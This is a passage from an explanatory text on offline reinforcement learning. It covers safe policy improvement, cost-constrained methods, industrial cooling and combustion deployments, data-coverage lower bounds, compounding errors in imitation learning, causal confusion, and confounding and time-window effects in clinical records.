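*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), by Jin and colleagues, extends the argument to sequences of decisions. How far the learner falls short of another policy then depends on the margins along the path that policy would take, so a pessimistic learner can compete with the best policy that the log covers. For systems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues proved that no method can do better with the same data, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

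That guarantee is modest when the log is poor. If every recorded operator ran the plant wastefully, the best policy the log covers may be wasteful too. The guarantee also depends on a valid margin, and engineers rarely have a proven one for a deep neural network, so they use ensembles or conservative training instead.

Many plant managers would accept a simpler guarantee, that the new controller will do no worse than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced a method called SPIBB that aims for this. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action, and it optimises only the probabilities of the other actions.

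For example, suppose the old policy chose low flow 70% of the time in some state, medium flow 20% and high flow 10%, but the log contains only four cases of high flow. If the threshold is ten cases, the new policy keeps high flow at 10%, whatever its estimated value. It gives the other 90% to low or medium flow, whichever has the higher estimated value. A looser version lets the new policy lower the probability of a rarely recorded action that looks bad, but never raise the probability of a rarely recorded action.

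The resulting policy is, with a chosen probability, at most a calculable amount worse than the old one. A higher threshold makes that amount smaller but leaves less room for improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) found that a threshold of ten was the best compromise in its experiments. SPIBB needs the old policy's probability of choosing each action, which a hospital can't supply for its doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proved similar bounds when the algorithm estimates those probabilities from the log, but only for systems with finitely many states and actions.

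### Adding explicit limits

"Safe" in SPIBB means no worse in average total reward. A controller could meet that standard and still overheat a room every week, as long as it saved enough energy in between. Engineers who need to respect a limit can add a second number to each line of the log, called a *cost*. It might be 1 for every five minutes in which the room is too hot. The aim becomes:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ

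A common approach gives the cost a penalty weight λ and trains on the adjusted reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), where (1 − γ)κ is one step's share of the budget. The algorithm raises λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy stays under, so engineers only have to choose the budget. That would have suited the cooling project of Luo and colleagues, where hardly anyone could say how heavily to penalise a violation.

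The algorithm still has to estimate an untried policy's cost from the log, and the dangerous error is to underestimate it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods of this kind are often unstable, or so cautious that they collect almost no reward. The paper's method, O3SRL, avoids estimating the cost of each intermediate policy. It picks λ from five fixed values, and every ten training steps it updates the probability of picking each one.

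They compared it with eight other methods on simulated balls, cars, drones and ant-like robots, which had to run between boundaries or circle inside a safe area under a tight cost limit. These are the results for six of the nine methods:

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within the limit, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Copies only the recorded runs that met the limit | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | Adds a price on cost to an older offline method | 1 |
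| CPQ | Treats unrecorded actions as unsafe | 5 |
| CAPS | Switches between policies trained in advance | 6 |
| FISOR | Aims for no violations at all | 6 |
| O3SRL | Adjusts the price during training | 8 |

A safe record does not guarantee a safe controller. BC-Safe was trained only on acceptable behaviour and still exceeded the limit on seven tasks, probably because small copying errors led it into situations that did not occur in the safe runs.

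O3SRL's perfect score is also weaker than it looks. On the drone-running task, its average cost was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three training runs. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that wide means one run had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two had almost none. A firm that trained a controller only once could have got the one that exceeded the limit. The limit also applies only to average cost, so a controller can meet it and still commit an occasional severe violation.

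### Safety during training and safety in use

All of these methods share some safety advantages that don't depend on their mathematics. Training on a log can't damage the plant. When the simulated robot's value estimates diverged, the failure wasted computer time. The same failure while training on a hospital's records would not have changed any patient's treatment.

Training from records is also repeatable, unlike training on a live plant, where conditions are never exactly the same twice. Engineers can run two algorithms on the same year of records and attribute any difference in the results to the algorithms, or rerun last month's training to find a fault. Because training ends before the policy controls anything, they can check its choices in thousands of recorded states and reject it without trying it on the plant.

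None of this makes the policy safe once it is running. Kumar and colleagues point out that training never uses value estimates for unfamiliar states, but the policy may reach such states in use. A slightly unusual flow setting at 14:00 can leave the water at an unusual temperature at 14:05, so the next decision starts from a state less like those in the record. If the log also lacks the reason for an operator's choice, such as a noise from a pump, the value estimates will be wrong even for familiar actions. Two Chinese deployments show how engineers have dealt with these risks and how much evidence they collected.

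### Coal-fired power plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that advised on combustion at four large coal-fired plants in China. Burning coal efficiently involves adjusting 70 to 100 main controls, such as the valves that let air into the burner at dozens of points. The team reduced one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors to one or two million lines, spaced 20 to 30 seconds apart. The reward gave 80% of the weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. The system scored violations of the limits on load, internal pressure and temperature separately.

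The algorithm trained partly on the records and partly on a simulator learned from them. It discarded a simulated step if a little noise in the input changed the prediction a lot, and it reduced the reward for steps that had few similar records. It used the lower of two value estimates for rewards but not for costs, where the lower estimate could have understated the danger.

The published tests were short. At one plant, in Nanning, operators adjusted the controls based on the system's recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours at each of three power levels. Combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%, while nitrogen oxides stayed roughly level. The team estimates that a 0.5% gain at a 600 MW unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests only compared results before and after the adjustments, with no unit running normally alongside, so a change in the coal or the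 weather could account for part of the gain. Because operators made the adjustments, the tests are also weak evidence about what the policy would do on its own.

### Air cooling in a data centre

A later system did act directly on the equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that served a large video-sharing website. The rooms have 11 and 10 units, each with a fan and a cold-water valve. The policy set all the fans and valves under its control every five minutes.

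The reward penalised valve opening and the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power grows with the cube. At 80% of its speed, a fan needs only about half the power. The reward also penalised the temperature T of the cold aisles, the corridors that supply air to the servers, relative to a limit ρ:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

This is 0.05 when the aisle is three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 when it is three degrees above. The score therefore favoured keeping the aisle somewhat cooler than the limit, but the limit was part of the score, and no separate cost budget enforced it.

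Plain offline methods had trouble because the logs were small and narrow. The logs for the two rooms had about 180,000 and 140,000 lines, while benchmark tasks often provide a million for much simpler problems. The logs came from conventional controllers, and in one two-day sample several of these barely changed their fan speeds. An offline method can't improve much on such a record without guessing the effects of actions the record barely covers.

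Zhan and colleagues made the guesses more reliable by building physical knowledge into a model of the room. They linked each temperature sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it, so the model did not have to discover the layout from data. They also trained it to predict changes both forwards and backwards in time, and required the two predictions to cancel:

f(z, a) = −g(z′, a)

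Here z and z′ are the model's internal summaries of the room before and after action a, f is the predicted change forwards in time, and g is the predicted change backwards. The team justifies the rule by the time-reversal symmetry of physical laws, but warm and cold air don't unmix by themselves, so the rule may be better understood as a consistency check on the model. It is useful because engineers can apply it to actions that nobody recorded. In training, the policy received a reward for high estimated value and a penalty for straying from the recorded action or for choosing actions on which the two predictions disagreed.

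The team was not allowed to try rival methods in the data centre, so it compared them on a test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, running each method for six hours at each of three loads. Conservative Q-learning saved energy but broke the temperature limit, which shows that lowering doubtful values is not enough by itself to keep a room cool. The team's own method stayed within the limit throughout. It saved less energy when the team removed the time-reversal rule.

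In the production rooms, the operator first let the policy control only four units, while conventional controllers ran the others. It then let the policy control six, and finally all of them. The team averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. It reported energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits over more than 2,000 hours in 2024.

The savings are reductions in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers'. This ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% in the first room and from 6.0% to 4.9% in the second, so the savings equal about 1% of the servers' energy use. The largest savings come from comparing conventional control in May with learned control of all units in October and November, so conditions may have differed. In a closer comparison, the policy ran four units for 14 days and conventional control ran them for the next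 14. The policy used less energy at every server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25°C.

After 2,000 hours without a violation, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that violations occur less often than about once every 667 hours, or four weeks. This figure is rough because the policy controlled only some of the units for much of the time. It is useful evidence against frequent violations, but it can't rule out a serious failure once a year.

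The developers themselves reported both deployments, and Xianyuan Zhan was a lead author of both papers. Global Data Solutions, which helped to fund the data-centre project, also employed several of the paper's authors. On the project's web page, Zhan and colleagues advertise jobs at an industrial AI start-up they are building.

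## Situations and actions missing from the records

In the Chinese data centre, conventional controllers had barely changed some fan speeds, so the log contained little evidence about other speeds. Careful operation often has this effect, because people who run a plant well run it in much the same way every day, and each further month of records mostly repeats earlier ones.

### Why a fixed rule leaves an uninformative log

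Suppose that a rule always sets a pump's speed v equal to the cooling load L, both as percentages of their maximum. Suppose also that the plant's energy use follows this equation, with invented figures:

energy = 20 + 0.5L + 0.3v

Because v always equals L, every line of the log fits energy = 20 + 0.8L. An algorithm can divide the 0.8 between load and pump speed in any way and still fit the log. If it assigns all of it to load, it will predict that slowing the pump saves nothing. If it assigns all of it to pump speed, it will predict that halving the speed at full load saves 40 units, when the true saving is 15. No number of further records with v equal to L would help it find the right division, but running the pump at a different speed for an afternoon would.

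The general condition compares b(a|s), the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, with π(a|s), the same probability for the new policy. Without further assumptions, engineers can learn from the log how the new policy would perform only if

b(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0

in every state that the new policy reaches. In words, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy takes. If both policies start from the same states and the condition holds at every step, the old policy also had some chance of reaching every state that the new one reaches. A fixed rule takes one action in each state with probability 1 and never takes any other, so the only policy that meets the condition is the rule itself.

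"Some chance" may still be a very small one. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, use the standard measure of coverage, called the concentrability coefficient:

C = the largest value of ν(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of state s and action a in the logged data, and ν(s, a) is the probability that a policy produces them at a given step. The maximum runs over all states, actions, steps and possible policies. If operators chose low flow on 2% of hot afternoons and a new policy always chooses it then, the ratio for that action is 50, assuming hot afternoons are equally common under the operators and the new policy. For an action the operators never took, the ratio is infinite.

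### How much data the hardest cases need

Theorists have derived lower bounds on how large a log must be when it contains some variety. These bounds apply to every algorithm, but they describe the hardest systems of a given size, so easier systems may need smaller logs.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a logging policy that stakeholders approve before data collection starts and that nobody changes afterwards. For a system with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, the number of runs needed to get within ε of the best policy grows at least as fast as

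A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

even if the designers choose the best possible logging policy. A combination lock shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose that starting a machine takes 12 steps with two options at each, and that a wrong choice ends the attempt. A policy that picks at random succeeds once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts. A learner that can adapt repeats whatever worked last time, so it makes at most 12 mistakes and succeeds by the 13th attempt. With 20 steps, the figures are about a million and 21.

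Xiao and colleagues also proved that starting with a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the exponential growth. Learning from a log remains practical if the runs are short or there are few states.

A large plant has too many states to count, so designers describe each state and action by d numerical features and estimate values as weighted sums of them. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) made the generous assumptions that the true values of every policy are exactly such sums and that the log covers all the features evenly. Ordinary regression then works well for a single decision, but for H decisions in a row, any algorithm may need a number of samples that grows like (d/2)^H just to estimate the value of one given policy.

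A log can cover every feature and still miss a combination of them. For example, it may include many hot days and many days with a full building, but no hot day with a full building. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which each step has one unrecorded state, whose value is √(d/2) times that of the recorded states. Any error in the recorded values therefore grows by that factor with each step back from the end.

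With 20 features and six steps, the total factor is 1,000, so the policy is worth 1 if the average final reward is 0.001 and 0 if the average is exactly 0. Each final reward is either +1 or −1, so the analyst needs about a million samples to detect this difference in the average. With 12 steps, the analyst needs about a trillion.

Wang and colleagues give two ways to limit how far errors grow. The new policy can stay close to the situations in the log, or the features can be rich enough to represent the result of every backward update, not only the final values. The second requirement is hard to rely on because adding a single candidate function to the model can violate it, as Foster and colleagues point out.

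Good coverage isn't always enough. Foster and colleagues constructed systems with good coverage (a concentrability coefficient of at most 16) and gave the learner two candidate value functions, one of which was always correct. The number of samples needed still grew with the cube root of the number of states. A plant with 50 sensors, each with readings divided into ten bands, has 10⁵⁰ possible states, and the cube root of that is about 5 × 10¹⁶.

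A real cooling plant is a much easier case than these constructions, because five minutes at a poor flow setting does not cancel the rest of the day's savings and water temperatures change smoothly. The bounds rule out a general guarantee, but a particular plant may still be easy to learn from.

For most of the simulated tasks in NeoRL, Qin and colleagues generated logs with policies that added random variation on only about a fifth of their steps, or none where the system was already unpredictable. Some offline methods then did worse than simply copying the logged actions, or worse than the old policy run without its random variation. They concluded that more exploratory benchmark data had made such methods look better than they would be in practice. Xiao and colleagues similarly objected that the promising results almost always came from data generated by noisy versions of nearly optimal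 policies, which they considered unrealistic.

### The Google, DeepMind and Trane chiller trial

Luo and colleagues encountered this problem in their trial on working equipment at a university and a commercial building. They had no accurate simulator, and many of the 12 actions had never changed in the records of Trane's rule-based program.

The value model trained on those records often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone. Its predictions fitted the log well because the actions in the log hardly varied. In use, however, the controller had to compare up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes, and a model that ignores the actions gives them all the same score.

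Ordinary measures of prediction error could not reveal this fault, so the team wrote tests for it. The team worked with cooling engineers to list a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce, and checked the engineers' expectations against the records. For example, at a load of 200 tons (one ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), running two chillers uses more power than running one, but at 800 tons it uses less. For each test, the team took a recorded moment, changed one action and compared the model's predicted change in energy with the expected change. The average error across these tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

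The team first cut the model's inputs from the 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each part of the network only those relevant to its own predictions. The model did much better on the tests, although its ordinary prediction error sometimes rose. It still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, which mattered because those pumps use a lot of power.

The team eventually discarded the old fixed program's records and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the old records were about ten times larger. The team suspected that the program had tied its actions so closely to conditions that the model could not separate the effects of the two, as with the pump whose speed always equals the load.

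The controller's own data were more varied partly because it explored. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It generated combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded any combination whose average predicted reading, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, exceeded a limit.
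3. In 95% of cases, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest average predicted energy plus one standard deviation.
4. In the other 5%, it chose at random, with higher odds for combinations whose average predicted energy minus one standard deviation was low.

In an invented example, water must stay below 45°F, and the controller checks this limit by adding one standard deviation to the predicted temperature. A setting with a prediction of 44.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, at 44.7. A setting with a prediction of 43.9 and a standard deviation of 1.5 fails, at 45.4, even though its prediction is lower. Two permitted settings have predicted energy use of 100 ± 2 and 102 ± 8. The controller normally compares the upper ends of these ranges and takes the first setting, because 102 is less than 110. When it explores, it compares the lower ends and favours the second, because 94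 is less than 98. Uncertainty counts against an action in the limit check and in normal operation, but in its favour during exploration.

At a 5% exploration rate, the controller made about 14 exploratory choices on each day that it ran the plant. It was retrained daily, so the data collected under one day's policy shaped the next day's policy, and new data came from the situations that the current policy produced. The facility managers expected the controller to match the old program within a few weeks, so at 300 samples a day it had little data to learn from.

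This exploration was acceptable because its effects were mild and easy to stop. The building's own control system checked each action for safety and could change it. If the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or found no permitted action, the old program took over.

In the three-month tests that found savings of about 9% and 13%, the learned controller and the old program ran the plant on alternating days. The team left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller stayed within the sensor limits about as well as the old program, though both broke them at times. Engineers had tuned the old program before the trial, so the team expected larger savings at an average plant. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment ran close to capacity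 and left the controller fewer choices.

One of the improvements depended on an action missing from the old records. The old program had used a fixed temperature set-point for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The learned controller usually chose a lower set-point, which increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more.

The trial can't show which parts of the system produced the savings. Researchers normally find this out through *ablations*, removing one component at a time and repeating the test. Here each version would have needed a long run alongside the others, because the weather, equipment and sensor calibration kept changing. So no live comparison supports the decision to discard the old log. The savings grew during the trial, as they would if better data were improving the model, but the team also fixed software during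 that time, and cooler autumn weather may have left more room for savings.

### How a copied driver leaves the record

Human drivers produce more varied records than a fixed program, but competent ones rarely get into trouble, so their records mostly show views from the middle of the lane, with very few from its edge with the car pointing at the kerb. A policy that copies these drivers will sometimes steer slightly wrong. The next camera image is then a little less like the recorded ones, which makes another error more likely, and the car can drift into situations that no competent driver recorded.

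Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's at a given step, measured in the situations that the expert encountered. If each of T steps can cost at most 1, then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

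The bound contains T squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and a policy that never recovers can do badly on all the remaining steps. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the expected number of errors would be 0.06 if errors did not lead to further errors, but the bound allows an extra cost of 36. For a ten-minute drive, the figures are 0.6 and 3,600. This quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

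More recordings of good driving may not help, because they contain the same situations. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing ones:

1. The expert drives, and the algorithm trains a policy on the record.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action that the expert would have taken there.
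3. The algorithm adds these labels to the data and trains a new policy on everything.
4. The last two steps repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Now ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself produces, and the extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can bring the car back within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. With u = 5, the one-minute drive has an extra cost of at most 0.3. But if the mistake sends the car off a bridge, the expert can't recover either, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

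Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game where the kart could fall off a track floating in space. With ordinary copying, extra laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and it stopped falling after 15 rounds. In a second game, a player trained by ordinary copying often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from further back, so the data contained no examples of a player right next to an obstacle.

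DAgger lets a learned policy act and has an expert label the situations it reaches with the correct actions. A fall is harmless in a game, but on a road this method means letting a flawed policy drive until it reaches dangerous situations, which training from records was supposed to avoid. A safety driver can intervene early, but then the expert labels only the beginning of each mistake.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in error as the task gets longer, even if it can consult the expert at any time. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee for plain copying that does not get worse with longer tasks, provided the expert always acts the same way in the same state and training uses a logarithmic measure of error.

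That guarantee requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when there are only a few options. But a steering angle or valve position can take any value in a range, so a copy will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in use can then exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The result applies to both copying and offline reinforcement learning, provided that the policy is smooth and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise.

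The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data. A correction that steadies one destabilises the other, so a learner that imitates the expert closely will fail on one of them. In a simulated example, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grow less with more complex policies, including those that commit to several actions at a time. Plain copying also works if the expert's runs cover a wide enough range of states. For a car, a skilled driver could deliberately leave the middle of the lane and record the recovery. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable, so that small disturbances grow, any method that learns only from the expert's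 runs will in some cases make errors that grow exponentially.

### Causal confusion

A copied policy can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. On the road, it will brake only if the light is already on, so it will never start braking. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car, so it drives better despite having less information.

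The policy's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between braking and not braking once every 20 seconds. A policy that repeats the last action agrees with the driver on 199 decisions out of 200. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

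High accuracy on recorded driving is weak evidence of safe driving. De Haan and colleagues reprint another team's results from a realistic driving game for two policies, only one of which saw the car's past positions. That policy predicted unseen recordings better. But when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did, with more than twice as many interventions and nearly twice as many collisions, although the counts varied a lot between runs.

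The log lacks the cases that would expose the error, such as a lit brake light while the driver is not braking. De Haan and colleagues obtain them by intervening. They train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs. To find which subset works, they either ask the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards. The search has to be selective, because 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets.

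Both options need something beyond the log, and the second needs live trials. The copycat paper avoids this by assuming that the misleading input is the previous action, so the algorithm can learn from records alone to ignore it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, so the example is also a case of the wider problem of confounding.

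### When physics or expert rules can fill the gap

Engineers may know roughly how pumps and cars behave, and so be able to calculate the effect of a setting that does not appear in the log. In theory, such knowledge helps up to a point. Simchowitz and colleagues note that exponential error is avoidable when the system's response to actions is known, although the calculation may be impractical. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) likewise uses known dynamics to improve on the quadratic bound for copying.

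For the pump whose speed always equals the load, suppose the manufacturer's data show that each percentage point of speed uses 0.3 units of energy. Subtracting this from the 0.8 in the log leaves 0.5 for the load, so the engineers can predict energy use at any speed. To do this, they needed one of the equation's coefficients from outside the log as well as the equation's form.

The method fails if that coefficient is out of date. A worn pump might use 0.4 units per point, and as long as its speed equals the load, engineers cannot tell from the log how much of the extra energy is due to the pump. In the chiller trial, mineral scale and dirt reduced the equipment's performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it at once. Physical laws therefore fill a gap reliably when they cover the untried action and engineers can measure the constants separately. Both conditions often hold for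 a fan or the path of a car, but there is no comparable law for how a pedestrian will react to the car or how a particular patient will respond to an unusual dose.

Expert rules are most dependable when they forbid something, because an engineer can know that a setting is dangerous without knowing exactly what it would do. Rules can also replace learning for a decision that the data don't support. In the chiller trial, a hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so choosing the number meant looking much further ahead than the model's 15-minute horizon.

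Such rules are hard to write down. The facility managers in the trial could easily recognise a violation, but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade settings that the old program was already using, which the team discovered only by comparing the two controllers' decisions during the trial.

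## Biased and outdated records

An algorithm can learn incorrect effects from a log even when the log contains many examples of every action. Operators and clinicians choose their actions for reasons. If those reasons also affect the outcome, the algorithm may attribute a good or bad outcome to an action that did not cause it. This problem is called *confounding*, and adding more records of the same kind does not remove it.

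### A drug that appears to kill

Suppose that a hospital has seen 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases of an infection. A drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% in the severe cases and from 10% to 8% in the mild ones. Doctors keep it mainly for the sickest patients, so they give it to 800 of the severe cases and 200 of the mild ones. With these invented figures, the hospital's records look like this:

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
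|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 336 (33.6%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the bottom row shows nearly twice as many deaths among the patients who received it. An algorithm without data on severity would learn to withhold the drug from everyone and would predict that 18% of patients would die, or 360 out of 2,000. In fact 600 would die, 84 more than under the doctors' own choices.

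Pessimism gives no protection here, because the log has 1,000 records of each action. For the same reason, SPIBB would let the new policy depart from the doctors' choices.

If the log includes severity, an analyst can compare like with like. The death rate if everyone received action a is

P(death if all receive a) = Σₛ P(s) · P(death | s, a)

where the sum runs over the severity groups s. With the drug this gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%, and without it 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The drug therefore prevents six deaths per 100 patients. Reinforcement learning makes this comparison automatically when severity is part of the state, because Q(s, a) compares actions within the same state.

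Analysts can get the same answer by weighting. Each patient counts 1/b(a|s) times, where b(a|s) is the probability that doctors gave such a patient that treatment. Among patients on the drug, each severe case counts 1.25 times and each mild case counts five times, so the weighted deaths are 320 × 1.25 + 16 × 5 = 480 out of 2,000, or 24%. Adjustment needs coverage because, if doctors never gave the drug to mild cases, the records would contain no treated mild cases to weight.

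### Severity that nobody wrote down

A doctor may give the drug because a patient looks grey, seems confused or is quickly getting worse, but often none of this is recorded in the database. The log then contains only the bottom row of the table, and a harmful drug given at random would produce the same row. The algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart without information from outside the log.

Adjusting for an imperfect record of severity removes only part of the bias. Suppose the chart has a severity code that is right for 80% of patients in each group. Adjusting for the code gives death rates of 31.1% with the drug and 21.2% without it. The gap shrinks from 15.6 percentage points to 9.9, but the drug still appears to raise the death rate.

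Researchers can at least calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. The usual measure is the *E-value*. For a ratio of death rates RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, RR is 33.6/18 = 1.87, so E is about 3.1. A hidden factor that was 3.1 times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by 3.1 could account for the whole difference. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk by five, which is enough to make a beneficial treatment look harmful.

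In intensive care, doctors treat septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure, with norepinephrine, and sometimes add vasopressin or epinephrine. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices using the records of 2,415 patients at a hospital in Massachusetts. Of the patients on norepinephrine alone, 38.1% died in hospital, compared with 53.8% of those who also received vasopressin early on. But the vasopressin patients had started out sicker, with a median dose of blood-pressure drugs two and a half times as high.

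Adjusting for 24 recorded characteristics reduced the difference from 15.7 points to 1.6 (95% confidence interval −7.8 to +5.5). The E-value was only 1.24, partly because the estimate was already close to zero. A fairly weak hidden factor could therefore erase the remaining apparent harm, and a slightly stronger one could turn it into a benefit.

Adjustment reversed the result for epinephrine. The raw death rate was 6.6 points higher with added epinephrine than with norepinephrine alone, but the adjusted rate was 9.7 points lower, with an interval that just excluded zero. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 568 patients from a multi-hospital database, the adjusted difference was +0.7 points, with an interval from −26 to +28. They called their findings a source of hypotheses, which seems right. An algorithm that simply maximised the estimated value from the Massachusetts records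 would have learned to add epinephrine.

The team also had to drop 620 of the 3,035 eligible patients in Massachusetts because their condition almost entirely predicted their treatment. Hardly any comparable patients had received a different treatment, so the adjusted results do not reliably apply to that fifth of the group.

Better statistical methods can't recover information that is missing from the data. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that the data behind OVISS, a 2025 study that trained a policy for starting vasopressin, left out antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection.

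Industrial logs can have the same gap. If operators slow a pump whenever it rattles, but nobody records the rattle, low speed will seem to cause breakdowns. A learned controller produces cleaner records in this respect, because it reacts only to inputs that engineers can store.

### Actions in the wrong order

An algorithm can also mistake a cause for an effect if the log has events in the wrong order. Hospital data are prone to this because measurements and treatments happen at irregular times. Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect regular steps, so researchers usually divide each patient's stay into equal windows and combine whatever happened in each one.

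*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to health records and finds that 43 used data resampled at regular intervals. The usual window for sepsis is four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour windows, and traces the practice to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for choosing doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

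Suppose a patient's blood glucose is normal until 08:00 and reaches 14 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which is too high, at 09:00. A nurse increases the insulin at 09:14, and the glucose is back to normal by 11:30. If the log pairs the insulin with the average glucose between 08:00 and 12:00, the recorded state already includes the insulin's effect. The algorithm is then trained on data in which the nurse appears to have responded to mildly raised glucose rather than to 14 mmol/L.

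To avoid this, researchers can pair each action with the measurements from the window before it, as Sun and Tang do. But glucose was normal from 04:00 to 08:00, so the logged sequence is now normal glucose, then more insulin, then high glucose. The spike that made the nurse give more insulin now appears to result from it, and an algorithm trained on enough such records will learn that insulin raises blood sugar.

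How often this happens depends on the delay d between the measurement and the response, and on the window width w. If the measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere in a window, then

P(both fall in the same window) = 1 − d/w

Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading. The median delay was 14 minutes. By the formula, a pair 14 minutes apart falls into the same one-hour window 77% of the time and the same four-hour window 94%. The measured share of reversed pairs was over 70% and rose as the windows got wider.

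Averaging also hides emergencies. A blood glucose reading of 3 mmol/L is dangerously low and one of 12 is too high, but their average of 7.5 looks healthy.

To find out how much harm this does, the team ran a trial on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that American regulators accept as a substitute for animal tests. A reasonably competent controller stood in for the clinician and changed the insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team trained three algorithms (plain copying, IQL and conservative Q-learning) on the controller's original records and on versions resampled at ten minutes, two hours and four hours, with 50 training runs for each combination.

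On the original records, IQL and conservative Q-learning clearly beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing. The team also estimated the policies' performance from the same windowed records, but this did not reveal the problem. The estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's score, although the policies at best matched it.

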